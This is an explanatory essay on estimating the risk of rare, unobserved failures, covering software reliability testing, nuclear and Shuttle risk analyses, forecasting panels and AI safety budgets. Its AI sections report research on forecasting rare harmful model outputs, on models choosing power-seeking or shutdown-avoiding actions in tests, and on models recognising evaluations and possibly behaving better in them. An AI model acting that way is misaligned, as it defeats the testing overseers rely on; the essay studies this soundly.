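Computers have become much faster since then. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back on their article in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that testers can now simulate very long runs. They think other doubts now matter more, such as whether the test equipment and the check on each answer's correctness are completely trustworthy. Even a billion simulated hours reveal little about a failure if the simulator leaves out the conditions that cause it.

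### Finding faults and fixing them

Most programs do fail during testing, and engineers repair them and carry on. This makes the programs more reliable, but with diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini followed the testing of a military-style command and control system through 130 failures, estimating the average time to the next failure as they went:

| Failures so far | Total testing time | Estimated mean time to next failure |
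|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

Between the first row and the last, testing time rose nearly twelvefold, but the mean time to failure rose less than fourfold. If that pattern continued, making the program ten times as reliable would take about eighty times as much testing.

The faults that make a program fail most often tend to show up first. As engineers remove them, the program fails less often, so the next fault takes longer to find, and removing it makes less difference. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and engineers must run the program for a long time again to be confident that it has not.

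Butler and Finelli extended the trend for six programs from an earlier experiment until each would be reliable enough for a critical flight system. Finding the last fault alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, even if the trend held that far.

This is a reason to stop paying for tests as proof of extreme reliability, but engineers still need tests to find faults. The National Research Council calls testing indispensable even for a program proved correct. It also cites the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who thought the main value of tests was to expose weaknesses in programmers' methods and skills. A team that responds to a failed test by changing its methods may prevent many faults that no test would have found.

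### Evidence other than testing

Engineers also rely on mathematical proofs, redundancy and good working methods. Littlewood and Strigini thought each could justify some confidence, but far less than a claim of one failure in a billion hours would require.

A proof can contain a mistake. Even a correct proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones. Researchers writing in 1993 expected that proofs might eventually give nearly complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of no problem where proofs already did. By 2011 the tools had improved, but the same researchers complained that nobody was recording how often "proved" properties turned out to be false.

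Redundancy works very well for hardware but less well for software, because programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program and an aircraft follows the majority. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment described by Butler and Finelli, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

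It would be just as hard to show by testing that the versions of an extremely reliable system fail independently. Butler and Finelli give an example in which testers could run the versions for a century and probably never see two fail together, even though the system was about 300 times less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently.

Good working methods are also weak evidence on their own. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable program n times out of n, someone with no other information should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that leaves a 1 in 12 chance of failure. This estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the new program is similar to the old ones and that someone established that the old ones were reliable enough. Yet some certification schemes imply that following the strictest procedures keeps failures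 below one per billion hours, and the National Research Council says such claims "have no scientific basis".

Combining several kinds of evidence allows a stronger claim, but Littlewood and Strigini did not think it would close a gap of several orders of magnitude. They recommended designing the surroundings so that safety did not depend on extremely reliable software.

### Claims modest enough to test

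The safety case for the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England originally required its software-based protection system to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues describe in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* how a review of the whole plant found that once in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the reactor had a simpler hardware backup. The regulators accepted this less strict requirement and licensed the reactor. Extensive realistic testing of the software later supported the one-in-1,000 figure with high confidence.

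Testing can readily demonstrate a limit of one failure in 1,000 demands. The rule of three requires 3,000 failure-free demands, and Bishop and colleagues calculate that 4,602 would give 99 per cent confidence. The original requirement would have needed about ten times as many. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He warns that when they can measure it, they may miss chances to reduce the risk if they merely follow a standard.

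Bishop and colleagues also worked out how to combine a limited test with an expert's judgement without assuming more than the expert has said. Suppose that an expert is 99 per cent sure that a system fails less than once in 2,000 demands, but will say nothing about the other 1 per cent. The cautious course is to assume that if the expert is wrong, the system always fails. The overall chance of failure on the next demand could then be as high as about 1 in 95, about twenty times the expert's figure.

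However, just 50 clean demands bring the cautious figure down to about 1 in 1,750, because they rule out a system that always fails and make one that often fails unlikely. More clean demands bring the figure closer to 1 in 2,000 but never below it, unless the expert also gives some chance that the system has no faults. So a short test can be very useful to someone who already has good reason for confidence. Whether the expert's 99 per cent is justified depends on how well experts estimate risks that have no record.

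Some reliability requirements have since become even harder to demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that the protection system of a proposed British reactor would be allowed no more than one failure in a billion demands, a requirement a hundred times stricter than Sizewell B's. They also denied ever having set a fixed limit on the reliability anyone could demonstrate. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the money for testing, so a funder has to calculate it for each case.

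### Self-driving cars

The amount of test driving needed to show that self-driving cars are safe is close to feasible. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated how far the cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. The US road death rate was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would have needed about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

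Companies have since covered distances on that scale by carrying passengers. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Alphabet, reported that its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. Even with no deaths, the rule of three would only put the death rate below about 2.4 per 100 million miles, more than twice the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. But serious injuries are much more common than deaths, so comparing their rates takes fewer miles. Waymo reported about 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

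That is strong evidence, though it comes from Waymo itself and applies to the cities where its cars drove. Waymo also changed its software, so earlier versions drove some of those miles. More importantly for a funder, most of the evidence came from deployment. That is tolerable for cars, as it was for airliners, only because society can recover from any single crash.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in AI systems

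The problem of scale is extreme for AI companies, which may test a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, on a few thousand questions and then release it to users who send it billions a day. But because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, testers can measure how close it comes to a dangerous answer even when it has not given one, much as an inspector can measure cracks in a wing that has not broken. The rule of three leaves out this information because it counts only failures.

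Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this to predict failures that had not appeared in a small test. They call the chance that a given question draws out a given behaviour its elicitation probability. They measured it for each question in the test, took the ten highest values, and extrapolated from them to a much larger number of questions. They found that the highest elicitation probability among n questions, p(n), roughly follows a power law:

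−log p(n) = c × n^(−k),

where c and k are constants that they estimate from the test.

For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 questions draws out the behaviour once in 10⁸ attempts, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so once in 10⁴. The exponent has halved, from 8 to 4. If it halves again with each further tenfold increase in the number of questions, the riskiest of 10,000 will draw out the behaviour once in 100 attempts, and the riskiest of 100,000 once in ten. A tester who asked each of the first 1,000 questions once would almost certainly not have seen the behaviour.

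Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For most of these tests, they used the probability that the model would give one particular harmful answer, which takes little computation. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure, compared with 72 per cent across all their settings. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low about a third of the time, against nearly three-quarters for a simpler method. A forecast that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, since a company may release the model because of it.

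Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* also tested whether a model would choose actions that gave it more power or helped it avoid being shut down. One question offered a choice between creating new policies and analysing existing ones. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. But these were invented multiple-choice questions, and a model might act differently if it had more freedom to choose.

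The method has three important limits:

- The questions in the test must come from the same distribution as those in use. Real attackers change their questions when the first ones fail, and users find new purposes for a model.
- Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for at most a thousand times as many questions as they had tested. Going from 1,000 questions to a billion is a millionfold increase, and the power law may not hold that far.
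- The testers must know which behaviour to look for. The method can estimate how often a known failure mode will occur, but it cannot reveal one that nobody has thought of.

Testers can also make rare behaviour easier to measure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five fairly small models. When asked each question once, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of the questions, so they looked equally safe. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each question, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of the questions and Qwen to 64 per cent.

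Sampling that many answers takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues altered the internal workings of each model to make harmful answers more common. They then corrected for the alteration. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, each appearance of that answer counts as a thousandth of an appearance. This technique, called importance sampling, needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many samples as ordinary sampling. With 500 samples, they could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three, 500 ordinary samples without a harmful answer would only put the probability below 1 in 167.

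In one study, rewording a question could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, even when the new wording was not an attempt to trick the model. So a precise estimate for one question is a poor guide to what happens when millions of people ask it in their own words. A funder would do better to pay for tests on a wide range of realistic questions than for extreme precision on a few.

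### Systems that recognise a test

There is growing evidence that AI models can recognise tests, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading language models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use much better than chance, though less well than people. AI companies have also reported cases in which a model remarked during a safety test that the situation looked like a test. A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently in it, but testers can no longer assume that the results will carry over to real use.

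More trials do not solve this problem, because they usually share whatever lets the model recognise a test, such as a scenario that is too neat. Suppose that a model with a dangerous failure mode has a 30 per cent chance of recognising the whole set of tests and behaving well throughout. Then d, the chance that testing reveals the failure mode if it exists, is at most 70 per cent, however many trials the testers run. If the failure mode had a 5 per cent chance of existing before testing, a clean result can lower that to about 1.6 per cent at best.

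Extrapolation has the same weakness. If a model behaves better during the test than it would in deployment, testers will measure elicitation probabilities that are too low, and any forecast based on them will also be too low.

A funder in this position should pay to make the test harder to recognise, even if that means fewer trials. For instance, testers could replay requests from real users instead of inventing them. They can also estimate d for a particular kind of fault by building models that have it and counting how many the test catches.

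## Estimating a risk that has no record of failures

Tests that find no failures put an upper limit on how often a system fails, but for a hidden failure the limit is usually too high to help a funder decide how much the danger matters. To get a better estimate, analysts commonly build one up from the parts of the system, compare the system with similar ones that have a record, question experts, or set up a panel of forecasters. Nuclear reactors and the Space Shuttle are useful checks on the first three methods because people estimated their risks early, before the accidents happened.

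### Building the number from parts

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission wanted to know how likely a commercial reactor was to melt its core. Reactors of the type then in use had run for only about 200 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year), and no core had melted. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led a team of 60 that spent three years and about $4 million on the question. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published their answer as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975).

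The team used two kinds of diagram. An *event tree* starts with one fault, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system depending on whether it works. Each path through the tree is a possible accident. A *fault tree* starts with the failure of one safety system and traces it back to the pumps, valves and operators that could cause it. Engineers have records of how often pumps and valves fail, so they can calculate the probability that the whole system will fail, even if it never has.

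Suppose a plant loses outside power once in ten years and then needs at least one of two emergency pumps to keep its fuel from melting. Each pump fails to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in 10,000, and the core melts once in 100,000 years. But if a flood also disables both pumps in one of every 1,000 outages, the core melts about once in 9,000 years, and an analyst who leaves out the flood misses about nine-tenths of the risk.

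Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. They thought that an accident at any of 100 plants that killed 1,000 people was about as likely as a meteorite strike that killed as many. They conceded that they could not prove they had included every possible accident, but considered it unlikely that they had missed one that would change the total much.

Their figure was probably too low. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett count three core-melt accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in 15,080 reactor-years through the end of 2012. That is about 1 per 5,000 reactor-years, or four times the estimate. In *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012) note that counting Fukushima's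 three damaged reactors separately raises the total to five.

If the true rate had been 1 in 20,000, the chance of three or more accidents in that time would have been only about 4 per cent. But three accidents are too few to show how far off the estimate was. Rasmussen's team said its accident probabilities could be too high or too low by a factor of about five, and the record fits the upper end of that range. The team also studied only American water-cooled reactors, and Chernobyl had a very different design.

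The causes of the three accidents are more informative than their number. Benjamin and colleagues attribute the core melt at Three Mile Island to poor control-room instruments, which Rasmussen's team had not allowed for, and Chernobyl to operators' actions that nobody then included in such analyses. They classify only Fukushima as a known risk. That makes one accident of a known kind in about 15,000 reactor-years, which is close to the original estimate. A single accident cannot confirm a rate, but fault trees may well be roughly right about the failures their builders think of while leaving out much of the rest.

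Fault trees can also identify weak points even when the estimate of total risk is doubtful. The historian Thomas Wellock writes in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Reactor Safety Study* that an outside review led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised Rasmussen's method but called some of the calculations "indefensible". The commission disowned the executive summary of Rasmussen's report. The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months later and involved a small loss of coolant and mistakes by operators, both of which Rasmussen's team had named as important contributors to the risk of a meltdown. A list of such contributors may be more useful than the total to someone choosing what to research.

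There is reason to expect the totals to be too low. Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?*, argue that the calculation cannot account for links between the event that starts an accident and the systems meant to stop it. At Fukushima, the tsunami flooded the backup generators when the reactors needed them. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reviews earlier comparisons of such calculations with experience and reports that almost all found large underestimates. In a later study, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission advised caution about calculated core damage rates below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. It also noted that experience had revealed new ways to recover from an accident, so not every omission makes the estimate too low.

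The largest accidents may be the hardest to estimate. Sornette and colleagues compared a risk curve that Rasmussen's team produced in the 1970s with 99 nuclear accidents and incidents, and found that losses above a billion dollars were about a hundred times as frequent as predicted. Recorded losses ten times as large were only about a fifth as frequent. They suggest that accidents grow in stages. If each stage has a 1 in 5 chance of leading to another that does ten times the damage, losses follow roughly this pattern. However, the recorded losses included lost production and damage to the plants, which Rasmussen's team left out of its property costs, so the gap is probably smaller than a hundredfold.

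### Comparing with similar technologies

An analyst can estimate a system's risk from how often similar systems, called its *reference class*, have failed, without analyzing its parts. This method needs a reasonably complete record of past cases and a defensible view of which ones are similar.

Earlier solid-fuel rockets were an obvious reference class for the Shuttle. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of *Challenger* and its crew of seven in January 1986. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that a range safety officer found that 121 of nearly 2,900 rocket flights had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for a mature design, and that with great care engineers might get the failure rate below 1 in 100. Each Shuttle used two solid rockets, which doubled the risk.

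NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Officials rejected comparisons with earlier rockets because those had carried no crew. They argued that a crewed vehicle's chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0", which assumed what they needed to show.

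NASA eventually flew 135 Shuttle missions and lost two, *Challenger* and, in 2003, *Columbia*. If the risk were 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of two or more losses would be about 39 per cent. At 1 in 100,000, it would be about one in a million. The record fits the engineers' estimate and almost rules out the managers'.

Other analysts estimated the risk at various times, as Benjamin and colleagues recount:

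| Date of estimate | Basis | Chance of losing the crew, per flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | Judgement plus failure data | About 1 in 35 |
| 1995 | Partial model of the system | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | Similar model, less integrated | 1 in 234 |
| 2003–2010 | Full model, after *Columbia* | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |
| Hindsight | Full model applied to the first flight | 1 in 12 |

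More elaborate methods did not always give better estimates. The 1983 estimate, which drew on failure data, came closer to the early risk than the partial models of the 1990s did, although NASA had improved the Shuttle by then. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk hardly fell during the first 25 flights and fell substantially only after engineers had learned from accidents what to fix. Even at a risk of 1 in 12 per flight, the Shuttle had about a one in eight chance of completing the 24 successful flights before *Challenger*, yet officials took those flights as evidence of safety.

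Before the two accidents, engineers knew that the rubber seals in the solid rockets could fail in the cold, as they did on *Challenger*, and that foam could break off the fuel tank and damage the Shuttle, as it did on *Columbia*. They underestimated both dangers. Benjamin and colleagues think the true risk just before the *Challenger* flight was about five times what a detailed model would have given at the time.

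The choice of reference class can change the estimate severalfold. Benjamin and colleagues looked at the first five launches of each of 15 types of rocket and found that 21 of the 75 had failed, or 28 per cent. Over all launches from 1957 to 1999, the failure rate was about 7 per cent. A funder assessing a new rocket should use the 28 per cent figure, unless the rocket closely follows an older design. The American Delta rocket had fewer unexpected problems early on because engineers had already encountered most of them in its predecessor, Thor.

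Benjamin and colleagues suggest using the record of earlier systems to correct a calculated risk. They estimate that in a complex system with little operating experience, unknown and underestimated risks typically add four times the calculated risk, so a calculated 1 in 1,000 becomes 1 in 200. For a new design, the multiplier ranges from about two, if engineers take their time and put safety first, to ten under extreme time pressure. Most of their data come from rockets, and they had to judge in hindsight what analysts could have known. The figures are good evidence that a first calculation tends to be too low, but nobody has shown that the same multipliers apply to gene drives or AI.

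For some technologies, people disagree mainly about which reference class to use. An advanced AI system could count as another piece of software, a new weapon, or the arrival of something more capable than people. These classes suggest very different levels of danger, and the last has no recorded cases involving machines.

### Asking experts

When there is no good model or reference class, a funder can ask people who know the technology. Experts may differ enormously even about a machine they have all studied. Feynman collected four estimates of the chance that the Shuttle's main engines would fail on a mission:

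- NASA's management said 1 in 100,000.
- Engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, said 1 in 10,000.
- Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre said 1 in 300.
- An independent engineer said 1 or 2 in 100.

No engine failure destroyed a Shuttle in 135 flights, but even that record does not clearly rule out any of the four.

Feynman estimated the risk from how often surprises had turned up. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 times in the first half and three in the second. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, which is about 500 missions. That gives a risk of 1 in 500 per engine per mission, before adding the problems that engineers knew about but had not solved. This method works only if a system runs long enough to produce failures that its makers can survive and count.

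Structured expert judgement tries to improve on asking experts informally. The organiser defines the event precisely, asks each expert privately for a range, and then has them compare reasons and revise their answers. In a version developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, the experts also answer test questions whose answers the organiser already knows, and those who do well get more weight. The test questions need to resemble the real one, and such questions are hard to find for an event that has never happened.

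According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, experts polled in 1957 put the chance of a major reactor accident at about one in a million per reactor-year. They meant an accident in which the cooling, the emergency cooling and the containment all failed. The Atomic Energy Commission admitted that nobody knew the true figure or ever would. Chernobyl and Fukushima both released large amounts of radioactivity within about 15,000 reactor-years, a rate more than a hundred times the experts' estimate. The comparison is rough because the reactors differed from those the experts had in mind.

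An organisation can also get good advice and ignore it. The philosopher Huw Price (2023) recounts in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that, in the last hours before the *Challenger* launch, engineers at the company that made the solid rockets argued for a delay because of the cold. NASA officials objected, and the company's managers overruled the engineers. A funder should therefore find out what each expert stands to gain or lose from the answer.

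### Forecasting panels

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to find out whether argument could bring people with opposing views closer together. The 169 participants included specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, as well as *superforecasters*, people with a good record of predicting events over short periods. They answered 172 questions, some due to resolve within a few years and others about the rest of the century. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of discussion, in which the organisers rewarded participants for accuracy and for reasons that improved others' forecasts.

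The views of the experts and superforecasters had barely converged by the end. The median expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, against 0.38 per cent for the median superforecaster, according to a summary on the Longterm Wiki.

In a follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed even more strongly. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. The participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. This is useful because knowing what evidence would settle the disagreement helps a funder more than hearing the same arguments again.

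By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7 per cent chance to the results AI systems later achieved on four tests, and experts 24.6 per cent. The biggest surprise was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent.

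Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably but still did not beat that rule.

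The institute also found almost no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risks, so the results do not show whose estimate of extinction risk to trust. But anyone whose low estimate depended on slow progress in AI now has a reason to revise it.

Skill at forecasting short-run questions may not carry over to unprecedented events. Forecasters on short-run questions can usually start from a trend or a past frequency, but neither exists for a new kind of event. They also learn from their mistakes when questions resolve, whereas nobody has ever had feedback on a forecast of human extinction.

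The third reason is that scores hardly distinguish between small probabilities. A common scoring rule takes the forecast probability, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and squares the result. Lower scores are better. If the event does not happen, a forecast of 3 per cent scores 0.0009 and one of 0.38 per cent scores 0.000014. Both scores are excellent, although the first forecast is nearly eight times the second. By the rule of three, it would take about 100 independent cases without a catastrophe to show that 3 per cent was too high. A forecast of human extinction in the twenty-first century concerns only one case, and nobody would be left to score it if extinction happened.

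Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts questions to AI experts, superforecasters and the public over three years. *Introducing LEAP* presents early results, in which experts expected AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about how quickly they would come. The institute had to correct its report of one question. That question asked people to predict others' judgments, and readers could easily mistake the answers for the respondents' own views of what would happen.

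A later round, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covered a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population, from any cause and from AI in particular. For many of the questions, respondents had to assume a particular scenario for AI progress. This improves on asking for one overall figure, because two people's overall figures may differ if they disagree about how capable AI will become or how dangerous a very capable system would be. If their answers still differ when both assume the same progress, they disagree about the danger.

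### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist at CERN, once put the chance that its Large Hadron Collider would produce a disastrous black hole at less than 1 in 10⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake, so when an estimate is this low, the main risk is that it is wrong.

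Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to allow for this. A calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. If catastrophe would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in that case, the possibility of error adds one in a million to the risk. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error.

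A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is, if anything, too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also cite a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. They recommend estimating the chance of a flaw in a particular case by examining the theory, the model and the arithmetic separately. For example, NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one team's software used imperial units and another's used metric ones, even though the underlying theory of gravity was sound.

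The correction matters only for very small probabilities. It would hardly change the Shuttle engineers' estimate of 1 in 100. For moderate risks like that one, a mistake could just as easily mean the true risk is lower. But Ord and colleagues point out that if the estimate is one in a billion, the true risk can be lower by one in a billion at most, and it could be much higher.

The formula's weak point is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is wrong, which is usually a guess. If that chance were one in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the total would be only about two in a billion. Most mistakes in a paper also don't invalidate its main conclusion. The formula is therefore more useful for showing that an estimate of one in a billion is too confident than for producing a better estimate.

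A funder can pay for a second argument that reaches the same conclusion independently. If that argument also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million, and with the example's other figures the total risk falls to about two in a billion. But people who share a theory can share its mistakes, as programmers did when they wrote separate versions of the same software, so the second team should start from different assumptions where it can.

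### How much evidence a large danger needs

Price argues that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. He calls this "big bang, low bar". If a precaution costs $1 million and would certainly prevent a loss of $100 million, it is worth buying when the chance of the loss is above 1 in 100. For a loss of $100 billion, that threshold falls to 1 in 100,000.

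Institutions already set different standards of proof according to how much harm a mistake would do. Emergency rooms treat many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack to avoid sending home one who is. Criminal courts accept that some guilty people will go free because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Price applies this reasoning to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop discussing an AI doomsday and attend to present harms. He argues that setting aside a danger on that scale requires very strong evidence, and that the editors had none. He does not claim that the doomsday is likely.

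If a grant-maker only multiplies probability by harm, anyone could get money by describing a big enough disaster. Philosophers call the extreme version of this problem "Pascal's mugging". A stranger with no weapon asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. However unlikely the reward is, the stranger can keep raising it until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

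Price accepts that the point is reasonable and gives two replies. The first is that any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern. That helps against cranks, but experts can disagree widely, and people who fear a technology may be more likely to make a career of studying its dangers. The second is that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. As a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk, he suggests the record of commercial flying, which he puts at about one serious accident per 10 million flights. The sceptics in the 22-person study gave a risk of 0.12 per cent by 2100, or about 1 in 800. A risk per flight is not directly comparable to a risk over most of a century, but the gap is so large that even the sceptics' figure seems enough to justify looking into the danger. However, people are not good at judging such small numbers, so the sceptics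 may have meant little more than "very unlikely".

A better defence against invented disasters is to ask whether the evidence favours a claim over its opposite. Without evidence, one person can claim that a research programme will prevent a catastrophe and another that it will cause one, and imagining a bigger catastrophe strengthens both claims equally. A stated mechanism, a past near miss or a failed test can make one claim more credible than the other. Price's principle then makes a good case for a cheap first investigation, but it does not show how much to spend after that.

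### What to put on record

Lewis's review criticised the "soothing tones" of the *Reactor Safety Study*'s executive summary, which put the uncertainty factors in notes under its charts. A funder should put the range next to the estimate, so that anyone who quotes one sees the other. Reporting the range is often more honest than reporting an average. For estimates of 20 per cent and 0.12 per cent, the ordinary average is about 10 per cent, but the geometric mean, which some forecasters prefer for widely spread probabilities, is about 1.5 per cent. A funder who reported either figure alone would hide both the disagreement and the choice of method.

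The record should also include the method behind each figure, the people who produced it, their stake in the answer and the exact wording of the question. The wording matters because "extinction" and "existential catastrophe" are different events, and a forecast for 2100 is not a yearly risk. If a figure came from a fault tree, the record should list what the tree's builders left out, and if it came from a reference class, the record should include the result for at least one other plausible class.

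When estimates differ, the funder should write down why. Two engineers may agree about how often a seal leaks but disagree about what happens after a leak, which an experiment might settle. If they disagree about whether the model includes the right causes, running it again will not help.

Finally, each person should say in advance what would change their estimate, and by how much. A sceptic might put a risk at 0.12 per cent and give a 5 per cent chance that a warning sign will appear by 2030. If the sign would raise the estimate to 1 per cent, its absence should lower the estimate to about 0.07 per cent, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the current one. If someone would raise their estimate after a warning but leave it unchanged without one, their current estimate is already wrong.

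## Setting the size of the research budget

A common rule for setting a safety budget is to keep spending until the last dollar buys no more than a dollar's worth of safety. A road authority can follow this rule fairly closely because it has records of crashes on similar bends before and after guard rails went in. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, so another $1 million for guard rails is worth spending if it will save at least a tenth of a life. The authority starts with the most dangerous bends and stops when another $1 million would save less than that.

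To apply the rule, a funder needs to know how likely a failure is, how much harm it would do, and how far more spending would lower the risk. For a hidden failure, estimates of the likelihood can differ more than a hundredfold, as they do for AI. The harm is often easier to bound, since the number of deaths cannot exceed the world's population. But the *responsiveness* of the risk to spending is usually a guess, because nobody has observed the failure and so there is no record of it becoming rarer as research budgets rose.

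### Jones's formula

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applied the rule to the danger that AI causes human extinction. He imagines a typical person who divides their income between consumption and reducing the risk. Money spent on the risk buys a better chance of living out the rest of a normal life. At the best split, the last dollar is worth the same either way, which gives

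s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × v.

Here s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, and δ is the risk. The responsiveness, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. The last term, v, is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption.

A life worth $10 million and yearly consumption of $56,000 make v about 180. Jones takes a risk of 1 per cent over the next two decades, which is lower than many AI researchers give. He thinks it plausible that η is at least 0.01, which means that doubling the spending would lower a 1 per cent risk to about 0.993 per cent. Multiplying these together,

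0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%,

so he concludes that it could be right to spend at least 1.8 per cent of GDP. This counts only the lives of people alive today. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, argue more generally that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports far more spending on catastrophic risks, without any appeal to the distant future.

In his full model, Jones lets the responsiveness change as spending grows. Some of the risk is beyond the reach of money, and the rest shrinks with diminishing returns:

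risk left = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^G].

The starting risk is δ₀, and φ is the fraction of it that money could ever remove. G is total spending, measured in years of GDP, and ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that one full year of GDP would remove. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1 per cent, φ and ξ are both a half, and the danger arrives in ten years. Spending an entire year's GDP would therefore lower the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent. Jones then calculates the best share of GDP to spend each year until the danger arrives:

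| Assumptions | Best share of GDP, per year | Risk left |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

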